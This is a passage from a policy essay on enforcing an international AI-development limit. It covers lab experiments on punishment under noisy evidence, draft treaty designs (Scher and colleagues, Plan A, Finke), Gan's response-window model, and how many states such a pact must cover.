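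Without communication, firms cooperated only 23% to 28% of the time, and the length of the waiting period made no significant difference. When they could chat at the start of each game, they colluded much more, and collusion was highest with the two-period wait, as the theory predicted. Communication had a far larger effect than the length of the wait.

Members of an AI agreement could similarly judge compliance at fixed intervals instead of reacting to each intelligence report. The best interval would depend on how fast new evidence arrived and how much damage a cheater could do between reviews.

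### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In all the experiments described so far, players could punish someone only by ceasing to cooperate. Other experiments let players pay to reduce another player's earnings. Many people do this even when they will not meet the other player again, although in theory selfish players never would. With perfect information, this kind of punishment usually raises contributions in public-goods games.

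Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni (2010) tested what happens when players are unsure what others have contributed. Players remained very willing to punish even when their information was poor. With more than a trivial amount of noise in that information, punishment could not sustain high contributions, and groups ended up worse off than groups that could not punish at all. Grechenig and colleagues suggested that when the evidence is poor, it may be best to prevent punishment by requiring a high standard of proof.

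Some of that harm could have come from the small number of rounds, since punishment costs money immediately and its benefits take time to appear. A later experiment therefore ran for 50 rounds with groups of three. Each time a player contributed, there was a 10% chance that the public record would show no contribution. In a round when all three contributed, there was a 27% chance that at least one would look like a free-rider.

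When the records were accurate, stronger punishment made groups better off. When they were noisy, ordinary punishment left groups worse off than no punishment, even over 50 rounds. Severe punishment raised contributions only enough to cover its cost, so groups ended up about as well off as if nobody could punish. If members of an AI agreement face the same trade-off, the worst choice may be moderate sanctions used often, as Pearce's argument also suggests.

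In theory, false alarms and missed breaches do equal harm to deterrence, since both narrow the gap between a cheater's risk of punishment and an innocent player's. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2016) tested this with automatic fines in a public-goods game. Both kinds of error reduced cooperation by similar amounts. But when players could choose which kind to prevent, they preferred a system that let some free-riders escape rather than one that fined innocent people. Governments may likewise insist on a standard of proof so strict that it deters less cheating than a looser one would.

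Sven Fischer, Kristoffel Grechenig and Nicolas Meier (2016) compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one person, acting as a central authority, could. The two kinds of group had similar results when information was perfect or extremely poor. At intermediate levels of noise, punishment escalated when everyone could punish, and much of it fell on people who had cooperated. Giving one person the sole power to punish prevented most of this punishment of cooperators, but it did not increase cooperation.

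This gives moderate support to letting an agency or council decide on sanctions in an AI agreement. The benefit would come from preventing retaliation against innocent states, not from deterring more cheats. The benefit would also depend on who holds the power, because the person in charge in the experiment had no rival to weaken or ally to protect.

The clearest support for the theory comes from experiments on targeted punishment. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, note that firms in a large market usually cannot punish only the cheater. Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, set up markets with two, four, six and eight firms, and in some of them let firms punish particular competitors.

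*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that, without targeted punishment, firms colluded more in small markets than in large ones, as in Huck and colleagues' experiment. Targeted punishment increased collusion in markets of every size. Among markets with more than two firms, the increase was greater in those with more firms. Roux and Thöni suggest that this may reverse the usual belief that collusion is easier with fewer firms.

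That agrees with Sugaya and Wolitzky's conclusion that a large group can cooperate if it can punish members individually. But it tests only half of their argument, because firms in these markets could tell who deserved punishment but had difficulty targeting it. The other half is their prediction that collective punishment fails in large groups when the evidence is noisy, which none of these experiments tests directly. Those with noisy evidence used pairs or small groups, and those with large groups showed players accurate information. A direct test would compare punishing everyone with punishing only the suspect in groups of, say, three, ten and 30, with the same error rate per player.

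### From students to governments

In the highest-benefit version of Fudenberg and colleagues' game, a player who defected saved about 7 cents and cost the partner about 27 cents. The students who played decided in 1.3 seconds on average and earned about $22 per session. A government would take months to decide whether to break an AI agreement and would hire people to look for loopholes, so it would probably find ways the students missed to exploit a lenient partner.

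Laboratory players also have the same options in every round, whatever happened in the last one, and nobody can win the game outright by defecting once. Ignoring a first offence is sensible when the next round offers a chance to respond, but a state that used its one unpunished breach to gain a permanent lead in AI would have nothing to fear from punishment after a second suspected breach. Experiments on leniency are therefore better evidence about late reports and small excesses over a limit than about a secret attempt to build a frontier model.

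Players could also practise. They typically played around ten games with different partners, and often behaved differently in later games than in the first. The experimenter told them the exact error rate. Governments would have only one game, and they would argue about how often inspectors were wrong. Another reason for caution is that groups that decide together tend to behave more competitively towards each other than individuals do, as Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found in a review of experiments comparing the two.

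Governments have some advantages over the laboratory groups. Most of the silent groups failed because their members had no way to agree on a plan, but diplomats can negotiate one. Strangers in a laboratory also lack the embassies, trade and shared history that governments can use to clear up a misunderstanding.

How AI systems play these games could matter if governments use them to assess suspected breaches. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was unusually unforgiving in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If its partner defected once, it defected in every later round, even when the partner went back to cooperating. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it became willing to cooperate again. Newer models may behave differently, but giving the same warning to any system that advises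 a government on a suspected breach would be a sensible precaution.

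## How many states an AI limit must cover, and whose cheating would end it

In most of the models and experiments so far, every player mattered equally. Some states matter more than others, so the size of an AI agreement can mean three things: the number of states that accept the limits (signatories), the number that could build a frontier model if they tried (capable states), or the number whose breach would make the others abandon restraint (pivotal states). An agreement might have 190 signatories, about ten capable states and only two pivotal ones.

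### Which states could build frontier AI

The United States and China can already build leading AI models. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both countries also have companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that few companies in the world can. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China had 15%. Their data are old for this field and cover only a minority of the world's capacity, but no third country came close.

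Other states might reach the frontier within a few years if they had enough chips. France has the model developer Mistral, Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, South Korea and Japan have strong chip industries, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres. Canada, Germany, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia are also plausible candidates. Two states are probably at the frontier now, and another five to ten could reach it soon. Most of these others depend on American chips, so the United States could keep the number down.

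Expertise is also concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and the six developers whose contributors they counted are all American or Chinese. But a state might not need many of these people. The head of an Amazon AI lab said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model, and a rich government could try to hire some of them.

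Dozens of governments could afford the full cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that the largest models of 2025 exceeded. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 training operations in about a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 13,000 chips three months. Those chips would cost roughly $400 million, and buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments would add a lot to that.

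The cost also falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed $400 million of chips could be trained with $15 million of chips three years later. Without a limit, outsiders would still be behind, because the leaders would have improved too. If the leaders stop, outsiders can catch up, so an AI limit can itself increase the number of states able to match them.

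Downloadable models let a newcomer skip much of the early work. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. An agreement could not recall those models, even if it stopped companies from releasing new ones. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models above 10^24 operations to 10^23 operations. By the same arithmetic, the largest cluster their draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

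### Three proposals for who joins and who decides

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In the executive council described earlier, the United States and China could each block a new policy or veto a decision by the technical staff. They could invite other states to join a discussion but would not have to give them a vote.

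The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans research into more efficient algorithms. Without that ban, the smallest cluster inspectors would have to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, eventually to the size of a home computer.

A state under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

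Scher and colleagues accept the objection that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty, but they think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. They suggest starting with hotlines and notices of large training runs. Another objection is that a state could break out quickly because the treaty leaves existing chips in place. They reply that destroying the chips might delay a breakout by a decade or more but would give up the benefits of today's AI, so they prefer strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

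It is also unclear why other states would accept rules that two rivals can change without them. The draft proposes offering them security and access to computing power, and sanctioning them if necessary. That may work on states that need American or Chinese chips, but Pakistan has already complained about this kind of arrangement.

Plan A is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, the United States and China would first make a verified deal to slow down. The deal would later include every country with a major AI programme or control over part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and frontier research would be public, so everyone could see what the others allowed. AI would advance more slowly, pause in the mid-2030s at the level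 of top human experts, and reach superintelligence around 2040.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how chips would accumulate during the slowdown, so a race after the deal collapsed would be much faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. To avoid this, each side could respond to a collapse by destroying the computing power the other had built since signing. It might use kill switches in its rival's data centres. Alternatively, each country could build its data centres near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

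*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario explains how the United States and China could destroy each other's chips but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In one 2031 episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives in. The critic doubts that either government would give a rival such power over its economy without a better way to settle disputes. A voting rule that suited one would probably not suit the other, and both might be unwilling to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

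It is also unclear when a state should use its kill switch. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but experts would argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also fear that its rival would use the switch for some other reason, such as being less dependent on AI.

One of the scenario's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and left it loose on purpose. He thought open research and a mutual threat would improve on the present even if governments had to settle each dispute as it came up, and he offered to adopt any better procedure. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a first step, but the lack of a procedure matters most when someone suspects a breach, because governments then have days to decide and little trust in each other.

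Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Responding to a similar doubt about China, the same creator of Plan A has said that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. The United States would therefore become keener if China caught up. The two countries would still need to find terms that both would accept at the same time.

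Finke assumes a larger founding group of China and NATO's 32 members, with weaker states still outside. The signatories would cap the computing power used to train a model and set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. If they could not agree on those conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

In Finke's design, a member could leave on four months' notice if an outsider was about to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long. He would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Excluding capable states therefore also makes it easier for members to leave.

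If the cap has a fixed end date, companies that expect it to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race, as Finke points out. A fixed date also weakens deterrence, because a threat to end restraint next year means little if restraint is about to end anyway. Finke replies that five years would give experts time to work out when it is safe to continue, which nobody can yet specify. Another problem is that NATO includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so several of the governments that control the chip supply would be left out.

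| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China lead, nearly all states follow | US and China, then states with major AI programmes or chip industries | China and NATO |
| Who decides | US and China, by consensus | Governments bargain case by case | Parties agree on conditions that a new body proposes |
| Monitoring | Inspectors, chip registers and each leader's own intelligence | Public research and audited data centres | Checks on training compute |
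| Response to a breach | Inspection, sanctions, force as a last resort | Bargaining, then destruction of new chips | Mainly damage to reputation |

### Why close rivals have less time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas (diffusion). When the leader stops, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the gap narrows, leaving the follower with only its own slower research.

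If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/s months. Here s is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the time the leader stops. In Gan's main example, diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, and the follower starts 6 months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

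Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a secret programme and restart its own. The follower gets 2.5 units if both countries pause, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it secretly develops AI and the leader doesn't respond in time. If inspectors make discoveries at a rate of m a month, the probability that they detect a secret programme within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating is no longer worthwhile for the follower when mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.38.

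That requires only a 32% chance of detection within the window, because a country caught cheating loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and its rival might not accept that risk.

Each country will also pay no more for monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries can afford enough monitoring only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

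The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the drawbacks of a sufficient deterrent outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

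| Change to the main example | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress | 7.6 | 2.5 |
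| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never holds |

A follower that relies on its own research is more dangerous than one that relies on diffusion, because its progress doesn't slow as it catches up. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could still start if monitoring cost half as much.

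If the countries are equal in ability as well, no country has a lead to protect it. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead a cheater needs to win. It can last about a year if the cheater needs a 12-month lead, but it never holds if six months is enough.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model also leaves out false findings and private evidence, which would probably make agreement harder. It assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. If reaching the level of top human experts first mattered instead, cheating would gain the follower nothing, since the leader would still get there first after restarting on schedule.

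Gan also calculates how long fear of AI would undermine the threat to restart. In the scenario behind the model, an open race has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would at first prefer to continue the pause even after discovering a secret programme. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, and the threat would become believable at month 6.1. The agreement would hold only from that point until month 10.4.

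These results raise a problem for Plan A, because its pause lasts five years, while the agreement in Gan's main example holds for a little over a year and a half. Plan A also deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no one has a monopoly on AI, and this would shorten everyone's response window. But its open research should make monitoring cheaper, and the ability to destroy new chips addresses the cause of the shrinking window. In the model, freezing the total amount of computing power would stop the window from shrinking.

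### What a third capable state would change

Gan's model has only two countries, so applying it to three is an inference. Suppose three equal states would each expect a third of the control over AI after a race, instead of half. The pause is then worth 1.9 units to each and a race 0.6, while a successful secret programme is still worth 3.2. Cheating becomes more tempting because each state gets less from a shared outcome but just as much from winning alone.

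With the other numbers unchanged, the response window would have to be at least 14.4 months. The window in the main example is only 12 months, so the agreement would fail from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower that minimum to 7.2 months, and the agreement could then last nearly a year and a half.

But the threat behind it would be very weak. With only a third of the control at stake, a state that discovered a breach would do no better by restarting than by waiting. If a three-way race were also more dangerous than a two-way one, it would do worse by restarting.

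A third state that was further behind would give the others more time. In the constant-speed formula, though, doubling the follower's gap lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to about 16, because diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide. A third state with little computing power of its own would take longer.

This problem is much more serious than the extra false alarms that another ordinary member would add. It arises only when the new state expects to compete for the lead, so adding a hundred states that don't expect to would not cause it.

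### Two leaders, five capable states and 183 others

Suppose an agreement has 190 members. Two lead in AI, another five are capable, and 183 are minor. As in the running example, each member has a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, and inspectors detect 83% of breaches. The members must decide which alarms could justify ending restraint for everyone.

| Alarms that end restraint | Chance of a mistaken collapse each year | Average life if all comply |
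|---|---|---|
| Only those about the two leaders | 4% | 25 years |
| Those about the leaders or the five capable states | 13% | Just under 8 years |
| Those about any member | 98% | About 1 year |

At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, restraint is worth 14.7 units to each state if only the two leaders are pivotal, and 9.1 if all seven states are. Deterrence hardly changes, with the required δ rising only from 0.57 to 0.63. Treating the five capable states as pivotal therefore makes the members lose a lot of value to mistakes and gains them little.

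Even an alarm about a leading AI state should not end restraint immediately. Suppose there is an alarm about China. If the United States resumes development, its payoff is 1 a year from then on, whether or not China was cheating. If it waits, its payoff is 3 a year if China is innocent and nothing if China is cheating and wins outright. Resuming is better only if the chance that China is cheating is above two-thirds.

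One alarm would raise the chance of a breach that high only if Washington had already put it at about 5%, in which case the alarm would raise it to 69%. If the follow-up inspections described earlier then confirmed the breach, the chance would rise above 99%, and if they cleared China, it would fall to 18%. So Washington should wait for the inspections if they can finish well within the response window. In Gan's main example, there would be plenty of time for this at first but barely enough after two years.

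A confirmed breach by a leader should not always end the limit. A company might have exceeded the training cap without its government's knowledge. If the government stops the run, opens the site and accepts closer monitoring, the other leader can treat the breach as something to correct. It might ask for a matching increase in its own cap to cancel any advantage. If the government ordered the run, or refuses to let inspectors in while the programme continues, the other leader has no good reason to keep to the cap. It must be ready to resume training above the cap, because otherwise neither leader has much to fear from cheating.

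A confirmed breach by one of the five capable states should normally lead to sanctions. The two leaders could close the data centre involved or cut off the state's supply of chips, and the state would find it hard to resist them if they acted together. The breach should end restraint only if one leader protected the state, or if those measures could not work before the state overtook the leaders, which is most likely if it already has a large stock of chips. Britain and France, two plausible candidates for the five, have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the Security Council, so threats of force against them would not be credible.

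Most alarms would concern the minor states, which would set off nearly four a year even if all of them complied. Inspectors should treat these as routine errors and correct them. A minor state that was cheating would probably be renting out computing power or failing to supervise a company, and closing the site would usually be enough. If the state refused to close it, it would deserve sanctions, but its cheating would hardly justify a race between the United States and China. However, if a minor state's data centres were secretly doing a leader's work, the members should treat the breach as the leader's.

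Taiwan and the Netherlands need separate treatment, because the most damaging way they could break the agreement would be to sell chips or chip-making machines to a state outside it. They could do this without training a model, and a secret sale could turn several minor states into capable ones. The remedy is to find the chips and stop further sales, since resuming AI development would only add to the danger.

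### A bilateral pact or a wider one

The case for a pact between the United States and China alone is that it would cover nearly all of today's frontier AI development, that a breach would be easy to attribute, and that only two governments would have to agree on the terms.

A limit that covers only one or two states is weak because everyone else can continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without binding anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far superintelligence is from that point.

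The prospect of outsiders catching up would weaken the pact long before they did. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance each year of reaching the frontier, so they take two years on average, and the pact ends when they reach it. Each leader then has much less to lose by cheating, since restraint will probably end soon anyway. In the running example, no discount factor below 1 would deter cheating. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the pact could survive only if the yearly chance of outsiders ending it were below about 37%.

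Including the five capable states would remove most of that risk but add false alarms about them. Even if any such alarm ended restraint, these alarms would add only about ten percentage points to the yearly chance of collapse. Including these states is therefore worthwhile if they would have more than about a 10% chance each year of ending the pact from outside. If members can correct or sanction them without giving up their own limits, a much smaller risk would justify including them.

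These calculations assume that the five would join and comply, and that joining would not make any of them a contender for the lead. An agreement that gave them advanced chips or published every frontier method, as Plan A would, might create the three-way contest that makes restraint hardest. Offering them access to approved models, or computing time in monitored data centres, would be safer.

Few minor states would threaten the pact from outside, but some could host data centres for companies escaping the limits. If these states joined, inspectors would have a right to enter them, and the risk of the pact collapsing would rise only slightly. Minor states could join gradually, starting with those that have large data centres.

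A bilateral pact therefore makes sense as a start, as long as it expands before outsiders catch up. The states that supply chips should join first, because their controls determine how soon others could become capable. Taiwan's disputed status need not keep it out, since it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The other capable states would have to join within a year or two, if the estimates of catch-up times are roughly right.

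Those states would probably ask for a vote in return. The United States and China could let them help decide how to handle breaches by any other member, and keep disputes between the two of them in a separate procedure with its own deadlines. Some governments would refuse to join on such unequal terms. But a rule that let five smaller states outvote Washington or Beijing on whether the other had cheated would probably fail the first time anyone used it.
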